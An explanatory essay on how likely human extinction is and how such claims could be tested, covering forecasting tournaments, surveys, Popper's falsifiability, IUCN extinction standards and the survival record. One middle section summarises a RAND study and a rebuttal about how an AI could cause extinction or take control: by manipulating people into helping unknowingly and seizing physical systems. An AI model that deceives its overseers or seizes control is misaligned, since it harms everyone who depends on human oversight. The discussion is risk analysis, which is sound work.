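The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% over several decades. Epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, but millions of the survivors' descendants are alive today.

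Rodriguez considers what would happen in the generation after a collapse of civilisation. She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half of all people had died and infrastructure was intact. She considers it very unlikely after a disaster that killed 90% and severely damaged infrastructure and the climate, and fairly unlikely even if 99.99% had died. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

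Her main reason is that survivors would be spread across many separate groups. As with the settlements in space, the groups are unlikely all to die out if their fates are independent. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, and each group still has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 45%. But Rodriguez thinks it would be too pessimistic to give such large groups only a 1% chance of survival.

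She also expects leftover food and supplies to last a year or more, which would give people time to learn to produce their own. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers. But she also describes how the Franklin expedition, more than 100 trained and well-supplied explorers, died in the Arctic because they lacked skills that the local Inuit had. Someone who survives a disaster in a city might have the same problem.

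This protection would fail in a disaster that affected every group. The climate could change worldwide, or an enemy could search for the groups one by one.

### Whether any cause would reach the last survivors

Natural disasters are unlikely to kill everyone. The chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 120,000. Some researchers think people would survive even an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause human extinction. To cause extinction, a natural disease would have to reach almost everyone on Earth and kill or sterilise nearly all of them.

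Human activities are more dangerous, but most of them also seem likely to leave survivors. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, which would still leave about 3 billion alive. Climate change and the loss of ecosystems could do enormous harm, but researchers have not found a plausible direct route from either to extinction. Several disasters in succession would be more dangerous than one, because each would weaken people's ability to cope with the next, but killing everyone would still be very difficult. The greatest uncertainty is about new technologies, especially engineered organisms and AI systems that escape human control.

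The RAND researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Their lead author, Michael Vermeer, summarises the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not rule out AI causing extinction through disease, though it would somehow have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberately heating the climate to an extreme could leave people nowhere to live, but the team found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in this.

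Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. Extinction couldn't happen by accident in any of the three scenarios. The AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control important physical systems, get people to help it without realising what it was doing, and keep operating after humans were gone.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, and a country of 9 million surrendered. An AI that had gained control of the world could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. The group also objects that RAND studied only three methods, while a superintelligence might find others.

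Their point about control is a good one. The German occupation of the Netherlands made mass murder much easier, and the occupiers killed about three quarters of the country's Jews. But most of the Dutch population survived, and an AI in control of the world might also have no reason to kill everyone. The argument shows that a takeover could make extinction easier, but it gives little basis for estimating how likely extinction would be by a particular date.

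### Bringing humanity back

Torres's minimal definition allows extinction to be temporary, whereas terminal extinction is permanent. This distinction has already come up in biology. The last bucardo, a type of wild goat from the Pyrenees, died in 2000. In 2003, researchers used its frozen cells to produce a clone, which lived for only a few minutes. People sometimes say the bucardo went extinct twice. If extinction has to be permanent, the bucardo went extinct only once, in 2003.

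If the last living person died in the year 3000 and machines raised a new generation of humans in 4000, would humanity have been extinct for those thousand years?

If the machines used frozen embryos, an unbroken line of living cells would connect the new people to us. Anyone who counts an embryo as a member of humanity could say the number of humans never reached zero. But a census doesn't include frozen embryos, and few people would ordinarily say that a freezer on an empty planet contained a human population.

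If the machines had only a digital record of human DNA and built new cells from it, the line of descent would be broken. Whether the new people belonged to Homo sapiens would depend on whether a species is a lineage or a kind.

The tournament's questions about humanity's long-term future avoided this problem. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that a biological creature counted as human if it met any one of three conditions:

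- It descends from people alive in 2022 through a chain of live births.
- It could mate with people from 2022 and produce viable offspring.
- At least half of 100 randomly chosen biology professors would classify it as Homo.

People rebuilt from a digital record would meet the second condition and probably the third, so they would count as human. So would exact duplicates of us in a distant part of the universe, though the tournament's organisers presumably weren't thinking of them. Uploads would not count, because they aren't biological.

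The example is most simply described as humanity being extinct from 3000 to 4000 and then existing again. If we said instead that humanity was never extinct, as someone might say that a patient whose heart stopped and restarted never died, then whether humanity existed in 3500 would depend on what happened 500 years later, as in the example of the virus that removes people's reason. It's clearer to call humanity "extinct" during the absence and add "permanently" when we mean that it never returns.

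How much the gap matters depends on what one thinks is bad about extinction. If humanity could otherwise have lasted ten million years, losing a thousand would shorten its future by only 0.01%. Someone who shares Parfit's concern for future generations could therefore think the revival would repair nearly all the damage. On Torres's view, extinction is bad because of the process of going extinct, so reviving the species would not help the people who had died. The new people might also know nothing of our culture unless the machines taught it to them.

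For most disasters, requiring extinction to be permanent hardly changes its probability, because nobody would be left to revive us. AI is an exception, since the machines could later bring humans back. If there is a 3% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100, and a 20% chance that the machines would then revive humanity, the chance of permanent extinction from AI is 2.4%.

### Why a claim needs a date

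An extinction claim needs a deadline because humanity is almost certain to die out eventually. The choice of deadline can produce almost any probability. If the risk of extinction is r in each century, the chance that it happens within n centuries is

1 − (1 − r)^n

The same risk of 1% per century gives a 1% chance of extinction over one century, about 10% over ten, 63% over a hundred and more than 99.99% over a thousand.

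In the tournament, the median estimates of extinction caused by AI rose steeply with the date:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Participants in the tournament also predicted the year in which humanity would go extinct. According to Williams, the median answer was the year 15,000 among superforecasters and 6261 among experts. These dates are later than their forecasts for this century would imply if the risk stayed constant. The superforecasters gave extinction from all causes a 1% chance by 2100, and at that rate humanity would have an even chance of being extinct by about the year 7400. The experts gave it a 6% chance, which implies a date of about 2900. The comparison is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it suggests that both groups expected the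 risk to decline after 2100.

In a separate survey of college graduates, the median prediction for the year of extinction was 2500. The median prediction for the number of future births was 9 billion, which is only about 70 years' worth at the current rate of roughly 130 million a year. Many respondents probably did not check whether their answers were consistent, so the survey is weak evidence of what the public believes about extinction.

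Philosophers who call an extinction "premature" are comparing it with how long humanity could have lasted. Suppose humans die out in a billion years because the Earth has become too hot. Someone who believes we could have settled other planets will call this premature, but someone who believes we could never have left the Earth will not. The word is useful for discussing how much value extinction would destroy. But a forecast still needs a date, because people who agree about when humanity will end may disagree about whether that is premature.

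### How wording changes the estimates

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament in which many of these forecasts were made. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants had four months to discuss their forecasts and received rewards for persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's mind much.

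The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 9% | 20% |
| The population falls below 5,000 | 1% | 6% |

Extinction is not always a catastrophe in this sense. If everyone stopped having children, humanity would die out without losing 10% of its population in any five-year period until close to the end, when only old people were left. But if we assume that extinction would usually involve a catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply that about one catastrophe in nine would reduce the population below 5,000, and the experts' figures imply about three in ten. The groups therefore disagree about how likely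 a catastrophe is to kill nearly everyone, as well as how likely one is to happen.

The pattern is different for AI. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while AI experts put it at 12%. Together with the extinction estimates, these figures imply that about 18% of AI catastrophes would lead to extinction according to the superforecasters, and 25% according to the experts. Most of their disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

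It isn't clear which group to trust. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts may therefore have been unusually worried to begin with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the groups did about equally well on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Those results are only weak evidence of how accurate either group is about events as rare as extinction.

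The format of a question can also change people's answers. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds, with different examples of unlikely events, the median was 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's employees suggested that the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, since many experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, but nobody has shown how much less.

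### Surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, published in 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues asked about an outcome broader than extinction alone. They asked 2,778 people who had written papers for leading AI conferences how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%.

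The 5% figure could also cover a world in which machines permanently ruled over eight billion living people, though it is often quoted as the chance of extinction. The researchers' probability of extinction alone could be much lower, and the survey results don't show how much of the 5% it accounts for.

Another group of respondents, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from human inability to control advanced AI, gave a median of 10%. This narrower question should have received the same answer or a lower one, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But a difference this large suggests that mentioning a specific danger made people take it more seriously.

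The table compares these figures with some other well-known estimates. Ord's are his personal judgements, and the rest are medians.

| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% |
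| Ord, 2020 | Unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | Next 100 years | 17% |
| Risk experts surveyed in 2008 | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | 19% |

The two tournament figures are directly comparable, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. Comparing either with the 5% from Grace's survey is a mistake, since the survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment. Writers also sometimes mistake Ord's 10% for a probability of extinction.

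The risk experts surveyed in 2008 were more pessimistic than Ord, perhaps by a wide margin, even though their 19% is close to his 17%. Their figure covers only extinction before 2100, while his covers every kind of existential catastrophe. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) found that estimates throughout the field refer to different outcomes. It reviewed 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard. Some of the claims referred to extinction, and others to the collapse of civilisation or a global catastrophe.

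Conditional forecasts can also be mistaken for unconditional ones. In a follow-up question, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, but 1% if they assumed that AI would match human abilities or transform the economy by 2070. Quoting the 1% without that assumption makes their estimate look more than four times as high as it was.

### The newest forecasts

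Participants in the tournament last updated their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of their forecasts about AI soon proved too low. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, but GPT-4, released in 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a survey in August 2025 in which superforecasters gave a median "P(doom)" of 0.15% by 2100. This is lower than the 0.38% that superforecasters gave for extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, but it doesn't show that they had become less worried. METR asked for an intuitive impression, whereas the tournament's participants had months to develop their forecasts. People also use "P(doom)" to mean either extinction or existential catastrophe. If it meant existential catastrophe here, the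 gap would be even harder to interpret, because the broader event should have received the higher probability.

Some recent warnings don't include a specific probability. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic said publicly in September 2026 that there was a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within the next decade. Any probability above zero fits this statement, including the one in a million chance that the median superforecaster in 2022 gave to AI causing extinction by 2030.

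## Which observations could refute an extinction claim

A warning that extinction has a non-zero chance is compatible with almost anything that could happen, so no observation could refute it. Observing a single living person would refute some other extinction claims. How far observation can test a claim depends on its logical form, the region it covers, and who is left to observe.

### Universal, existential and mixed statements

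*The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Popper, 1959) calls a statement falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. One white raven would refute the universal statement "All ravens are black" and prove the existential statement "There are white ravens." No number of black ravens can prove the universal statement, because there may be a white one that nobody has seen. No failed search can refute the existential statement, because nobody can look everywhere and at all times.

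Negating a statement of either kind gives a statement of the other kind. Popper compared laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement "There is no perpetual motion machine." "There are no humans" has the same form.

A universal statement is impossible to prove only if it covers an unlimited range of places and times. Popper contrasts such statements with the claim that no human being now living on Earth is taller than, say, eight feet. Given enough time, someone could measure everyone and either prove or refute this claim.

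Some statements mix the two forms. If someone tosses a coin forever, no run of heads, however long, can refute "After every head, a tail eventually comes up", because the tail may still come. The statement can't be proved either, because it also covers every future head. "After every head, the next toss is a tail" has a deadline, so two heads in a row refute it.

### What would settle each kind of claim

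Suppose for now that an extinction claim covers everywhere that people live.

"There will be no humans after 2100" is a universal statement, so a single human alive on 1 January 2101 would refute it. No human could confirm it, because a human who was there to check would be a counterexample. Machines or visiting aliens could search the Earth and find nobody, but that would show only that humans were absent at the time of the search. The claim also covers all later dates, and the machines might one day raise new people from frozen embryos.

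Most forecasts are about "extinction by 2100". On the minimal definition, such a forecast is true if nobody exists at some moment before the deadline, even if people exist again afterwards. Somebody alive in 2101 therefore refutes it only if there was no gap. This is usually easy to establish, because a mother is alive when she gives birth, so an unbroken line of mothers from today to 2101 means that there was always at least one human. Only people created by machines would need historical records to rule out a gap, because they would have no such line of mothers.

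"Humanity will go extinct some day" is a mixed statement with no deadline. People who are alive in the year 3000, or in the year 3,000,000, do nothing to refute it, because extinction may still be ahead of them. The opposite claim, "humanity will never go extinct", would fail if there were a single moment without humans, but no human could witness that moment. Nobody could confirm it either, since there is no last day on which to check. One of these two claims must be true, yet ordinary human observers could never establish which. (People whom machines had brought back after a gap could.)

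The two claims are still not equally well supported, because well-tested physics predicts that the universe will run out of usable energy. Popper allowed for this kind of indirect support. He held that an existential statement is untestable in isolation but can make a larger theory more testable.

A conditional claim of the form "if X happens, humanity will go extinct" is refuted if X happens and people survive. For example, the first atomic bomb test refuted the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. If the fear had been correct, nobody would have been left to confirm it. Without the test, only calculation could have counted against the claim.

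Conditional claims are also easy to protect from refutation. For example, someone might claim that "if there is a full-scale nuclear war, everyone will die". If people are alive ten years after a war, a defender can reply that the deaths are still to come, or that the war wasn't full-scale. A version that specified 5,000 warheads and a ten-year deadline would rule out both replies.

The forecast "There is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100" is compatible with both extinction and survival, so neither outcome refutes it. Other evidence can still count against the forecast or the forecaster.

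### How the region changes the test

Humans can confirm a human extinction if they are outside the region where it happened. If there were a permanent settlement on Mars, its people could search the Earth and find no humans. Biologists often work with restricted regions too. IPBES, an international panel on biodiversity, defines *extinction* as something that can happen to a species locally, regionally or globally.

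A claim that there are no humans in a region is easier to refute, in principle, if the region is larger. One person on Mars would refute "there are no humans in the Solar System" but not "there are no humans on the Earth". The wider claim requires more places to be empty of humans, so it has more possible counterexamples and is less likely to be true.

The extra counterexamples may be hard to see. If only Earth's descendants count as human, a claim that humanity is absent from all of space at the start of 2101 covers only a sphere about 74 light years in radius. But light from the edge of that sphere would take another 74 years to reach Earth, so observers here could not finish checking it until about 2175.

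If the only survivors were settlers beyond the Earth's horizon, the claim that humanity had died out would be false. The settlers would know this, but no observer on Earth could discover it by looking.

If duplicates count as human, the region to be searched has no limit. Suppose everyone descended from people on Earth has died, and their machines search the universe for surviving humans. The machines can never confirm that humans are extinct, because they cannot search an infinite volume. They also cannot refute the claim, because any surviving duplicates are far too distant to see.

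Popper noticed that words like "dog" and "mammal" are ambiguous. They can refer to a race of animals on our planet, or to any physical body with certain properties, wherever it may be. This is close to the difference between treating a species as an individual and treating it as a kind. If "human" is used in the first sense, the search is limited to places that people from the Earth could have reached, whereas the second sense rules out no place.

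### Evidence about places nobody can see

Knobe and colleagues consider the objection that we can know nothing about regions we cannot observe. They reply that we may be able to observe some of them later. This is true of galaxies just outside the present limit of observation, whose light is still on its way to us, but duplicates are probably vastly farther away, so the reply helps little with them.

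They also argue that direct observation is unnecessary. If tests here give us good reason to believe a physical theory, we also have good reason to believe what it implies about distant regions we will never see.

In science, a claim that something exists often becomes testable when a theory predicts its properties. "There is an element 72 somewhere" would have been untestable by itself. Popper describes how every attempt to find the chemical element with atomic number 72 failed until the physicist Niels Bohr derived several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for, and they found the element, now called hafnium.

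The same reasoning works well for settlers beyond the horizon. If records showed that a million people had left in sound ships, and no known physical or biological process would have killed them, we could reasonably believe that some of them or their descendants were alive.

This reasoning is less secure for duplicates because nobody will ever find one, whereas Bohr's theory led to a discovery in the laboratory. The tests are also limited, since a finite but extremely large universe could look exactly like an infinite one from here. Knobe and colleagues are right that evidence can support claims about things we cannot see, but it supports the existence of duplicates only as strongly as it supports the theories on which space is large enough to contain them.

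Popper was also suspicious of arguments that rely on unlimited chances. If particles move at random for long enough, they will eventually move for a while, by chance, just as the law of gravity requires. One could explain any observation this way, so Popper considered such explanations useless to science. He criticised the biologist J. B. S. Haldane for arguing that the universe is almost certain to wind itself up again if we wait long enough. The idea that random fluctuations will keep some civilisation going past any given date is open to the same criticism. It may be true, but failing to observe such a civilisation could never count against it.

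### How biologists declare a species extinct

Biologists regularly have to decide whether a species is extinct without being able to look everywhere. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the best-known catalogue of threatened species. Its guidelines, which do not cover humans, define extinction as a population of zero, counting every individual and not only those old enough to breed (IUCN, 2024).

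According to Discover Magazine's *How Do We Know When a Species Is Extinct?*, IUCN for decades let biologists declare a species extinct if nobody had seen it for 50 years. In the 1990s it adopted a stricter standard of "no reasonable doubt" that the last individual has died. To meet this standard, an earlier edition of the *Red List Guidelines* requires biologists to search all known or likely habitat across the species' historical range, at the right times of day and year, and for long enough to suit its life cycle.

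The standard is high partly because conservationists usually stop protecting a species once they believe it is extinct, which may kill off the last survivors if they are wrong. They call this the Romeo Error, after the character who gives up on Juliet while she is still alive. The term first referred to the Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird from the Philippines. Experts had thought it was extinct because they believed none of its forest was left, but observers found it again in 1992, after 86 years without a record.

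Similar discoveries continue:

- Rats wiped out a large stick insect on Lord Howe Island, near Australia, around 1920. Černá (2026), in *Zvířata, která vstala z mrtvých*, describes how scientists found a tiny population in 2001 on a single bush on an isolated rock in the sea. The insect was gone from the island but not from the world.
- Scientists knew two New Guinea marsupials only from fossils and thought they had been gone for more than 6,000 years. Space Daily's *Two marsupial species once known to science only from fossils* (2026) reports that both are alive. The evidence included museum specimens, photographs and the knowledge of Indigenous elders.
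- The Ethiopian water mouse was known from one specimen, collected in 1927. Researchers now say they have found it alive, according to National Geographic's *Scientists Thought This Amphibious Mouse Was Extinct* (2026), though the identification still needs confirmation.

Declarations of extinction are sometimes wrong. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* counts at least four mammal species that people had seen since 1500, then believed extinct, and then rediscovered. Comparing these with 351 mammal extinctions over the past 126,000 years gives a rate of about 1%, so the study allows a 1% chance that each species seen since 1500 and now considered extinct is still alive. This is probably too low for recent losses, because the 351 include many animals that vanished long before 1500, while all four rediscoveries are of species seen since then.

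IUCN also recommends estimating the probability that a species is extinct. Under its guidelines, a species generally counts as Extinct at 90% or more and as "Possibly Extinct" between 50% and 90%. In one method, biologists estimate the chance that threats were severe enough to wipe out a local population and the chance that they affected the species' whole range, then multiply the two. For example, estimates of 95% and 80% give a 76% chance of extinction.

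Another method uses failed searches. Suppose a survey covers 60% of a species' habitat, has a 70% chance of recording the animal if it is there, and has a 90% chance of identifying it correctly. In a simplified version of the method, the chance of detecting a surviving animal is

0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.378

so the survey misses it 62.2% of the time. If biologists start with even odds that the species is extinct, then after k independent failed surveys the probability of extinction is

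1 / (1 + 0.622^k)

The probability that the species is extinct is 62% after one survey that finds no animals and 91% after five, which is just enough to call it extinct. But the surveys have to cover different parts of the habitat. If every survey covered the same 60%, and any surviving animals stayed in the other 40%, no number of surveys could raise the probability above about 71%.

The same calculation shows why nobody could confirm human extinction across infinite space. Any finite search covers 0% of an infinite region, so finding no humans would not change the probability of extinction.

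Humans on Earth would be easier to find than most animals, because they are large, light fires and build things. *What factors influence the rediscovery of lost tetrapod species* (2024) finds that missing species are more likely to be extinct if they have a trait that usually favours rediscovery, such as large size, but also face a factor that makes rediscovery less likely, such as living on a small island. Species that are nocturnal or live underground may have escaped notice. Survivors of a disaster might also escape notice if they were living in bunkers or hiding from the searchers. The searchers would have to be machines, aliens or people from another planet, since any human left on Earth to search would be a survivor.

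The *Red List Guidelines* allow a plant that survives only as living seeds in storage to be classed as "Extinct in the Wild", a separate category from "Extinct". A similar in-between category would suit humanity if nothing were left of it but frozen embryos.

### Why one outcome can't refute a probability

A fair coin could land heads 100 times in a row, though this is extremely unlikely. Popper concluded that no finite series of tosses can strictly contradict a statement of probability. In practice, physicists reject such a statement when it makes the observed results improbable enough. Popper called this "practical falsification" and noted that it depends on a decision about which events to treat as too unlikely to happen.

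A 10% forecast of extinction cannot fail even in this practical sense, because neither extinction nor survival would be improbable enough to justify rejecting it. More extreme forecasts can fail. People alive in 2101 could reasonably reject a forecast that gave a 99.9% chance of extinction by 2100. If the forecast had instead been one in a million, extinction would count heavily against it, but nobody would be alive to reject it.

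Beard and colleagues contrast two ideas of probability. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in repeated trials, while Bayesians define it as how strongly somebody believes that it will happen, given the evidence. Human extinction fits the frequentist idea badly because, as the astronomer Carl Sagan put it, apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". A Bayesian forecaster doesn't need repeated trials but should give reasons, which other people can challenge without waiting for the outcome.

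### Scoring forecasters

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If humans are alive in 2101, the superforecasters' 1% will score 0.0001 and the experts' 6% will score 0.0036. Anyone who had said 0% would get a perfect score of 0. If humans are extinct, the experts will have the best score of the three, but there will be no people to work it out.

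Forecasters normally get the best Brier score on average by giving the probability they really believe. This works only if somebody calculates the score whatever happens. People can score a forecast of extinction only if they survive, so forecasters would get the best score by saying 0%, even if they believed the risk was high.

Sets of forecasts on other subjects are more useful. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 100 unrelated events, about ten should happen. If 30 happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because accurate 10% forecasts would produce 30 or more events only about once in 40 million times. This doesn't identify which forecasts were wrong, and a good record on elections and epidemics wouldn't show that the forecaster is accurate about extinction.

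Conservationists can test their extinction forecasts more directly, because there are many species. The IUCN classifies a species as Critically Endangered if it has at least a 50% chance of going extinct in the wild within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. If biologists gave each of 100 species a 50% chance of extinction and only five went extinct in that time, something would be wrong with their methods.

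Forecasters of human extinction have no such set of cases, but they might if people settled space. With 100 isolated settlements, a forecaster who gave each one a 1% chance of dying out within a century would expect to lose one, while a forecaster who said 6% would expect to lose six. Survivors could check these forecasts by counting the losses, but the count would not measure the chance of a disaster that killed everyone at once.

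### Testing the steps

Some researchers break extinction or another unprecedented disaster into steps, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. Beard and colleagues describe studies that use this method to estimate the chance that research on more dangerous strains of influenza will start a pandemic. In these studies, a laboratory worker has to catch the virus, and then safety measures have to fail to contain it. Another study treats nuclear war as the end of a sequence of four events that begins with a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962.

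People can test the early steps without waiting for the disaster. For example, a model might put the chance of a laboratory infection at 20% a year. If infections occurred in eight of the next ten years, that would count strongly against the model, because the chance of infections in at least eight years would be only about 1 in 13,000 if the model were right.

However, the final step is the hardest to test. Data on laboratory accidents are little help in estimating whether a pandemic would reach the last isolated community, and a model could be right about every observable step but wrong about that one by a factor of a thousand. Errors in two steps might also cancel out, so a mistake in one step doesn't prove that the overall probability is wrong.

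Researchers can disagree even about the observable steps. Beard and colleagues found that two teams had used the same simple model to estimate the same risk from influenza research, but arrived at probabilities more than ten million times apart. Agreeing on the steps still gives researchers specific numbers to argue about, some of which they can check.

The table shows how the five kinds of claim fare in three regions.

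| Claim | On the Earth | In the reachable universe | In all of space, if duplicates count |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be no humans after 2100 | One person on the Earth refutes it. People elsewhere can check whether the Earth is empty on a given date. | One person anywhere in the region refutes it, but people at home might never hear of distant survivors. | Any person refutes it. If nobody is left here, duplicates could make it false without anyone here knowing. |
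| Humanity will go extinct some day | Living people never refute it. People elsewhere could confirm it by finding the Earth empty. | Living people never refute it. Machines or aliens would have to search billions of galaxies to confirm it. | No search can confirm it. Evidence for duplicates counts against it. |
| Humanity will never go extinct | An empty Earth refutes it, and people elsewhere could see that. | Only a complete search that found nobody could refute it. | No search can refute it. Evidence for duplicates supports it. |
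| There is a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 | Neither outcome refutes it. The forecaster's record and tests of the steps can count against it. | The same, and the loss of isolated settlements would provide further evidence. | Evidence for infinitely many duplicates suggests that the right figure is zero. |
| If X happens, everyone will die within ten years | X and one survivor on the Earth ten years later refute it. | X and one survivor in the region refute it, if other people can hear from the survivor. | X and any survivor refute it, but nobody here could observe a distant duplicate. |

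## What our survival and place in history show about the risk

We can't repeat human history to measure how often it ends in extinction, but we know that our species has survived for about 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to set an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. Other writers have drawn much gloomier conclusions from our position in the order of human births.

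### The survival record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume that natural dangers, known and unknown, have given humanity the same chance r of extinction every year. The chance of surviving for t years is then

(1 − r)^t

The higher r is, the luckier we would have to be to exist. For two possible values of r, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is

(1 − 1/14,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.0000006

(1 − 1/87,000)^200,000 ≈ 0.10

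If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. The researchers conclude that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000.

The one in a million is the chance that we would have survived if the risk were that high, not the chance that the risk is that high. Someone who began with very strong reasons to expect a high risk could still think the risk is high after looking at the record.

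Both figures are also upper bounds on the risk, which could be far lower. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) treats 87,000 years as a lower bound on humanity's expected lifespan if it faced only natural dangers, and a million years as a reasonable estimate.

A risk of 1 in 87,000 a year adds up to about 0.11% over a century. The forecasters in Karger's tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at between 1% and 6%. If the bound of 1 in 87,000 is right, natural causes can account for only a small part of that chance, unless they are much more likely to leave a few thousand survivors than none.

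Other evidence fits these bounds. After correction for gaps in the fossil record, the typical species of hominin (the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives) lasted about 970,000 years. The highest estimated extinction rate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide hit the Earth about once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but they don't usually threaten extinction. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago.

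### Which humans and which dangers

The length of the record depends on who counts as human. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeat the calculation for several starting points:

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Homo sapiens fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
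| An older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| The origin of the genus Homo | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Counting the whole genus makes the bound ten times tighter, but the bound then applies to the extinction of the genus rather than of a single species. Homo erectus and the Neanderthals both died out while the genus lived on. For much of those two million years there were several human species, and one could survive a disaster that wiped out another. Only ours is left, so if Homo sapiens dies out now, the genus does too. But Homo sapiens is also far more numerous and widespread than any earlier human species. The longer record is a good guide to our own risk only if these advantages make up for the loss of the other human species.

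Neither record covers dangers that our ancestors didn't face. As *Extinction of the human species* points out, people have only recently had nuclear bombs and the means to coordinate their use on a wide scale, and future weapons may be even more devastating. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If the risk of extinction had been 2.8% a year, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving this long, so our survival doesn't rule out a risk that high. The record is even shorter for newer technologies, including advanced AI.

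Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are much greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural risk consistent with the survival record. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption that we can't test against that record.

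The bounds are still somewhat useful for natural dangers that modern life has made worse. For example, anyone who claims that natural diseases have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how air travel and other modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times greater than it was for our ancestors.

### Evidence that only survivors can see

If humans had died out 50,000 years ago, nobody would be here to study the human record. Anyone who studies it will therefore find that humans survived, however dangerous their past was. This may create an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because people can gather evidence only where observers exist.

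Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try to correct for this by supposing that a new species needs some time before it can study its own past. In one of their models, this ability arrives through a single chance breakthrough. Even if the breakthrough would normally take billions of years, the correction only changes the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, and 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. The change is small because, if the risk of extinction were very high, the few species that survived to make the breakthrough would mostly have made it early, and so would have a shorter past than ours.

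The correction is much larger if the ability to study the past always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Any species able to ask about its extinction risk would then have already survived at least 200,000 years, however high the risk. The researchers consider a fixed development time implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the ability to study the past could probably have developed faster.

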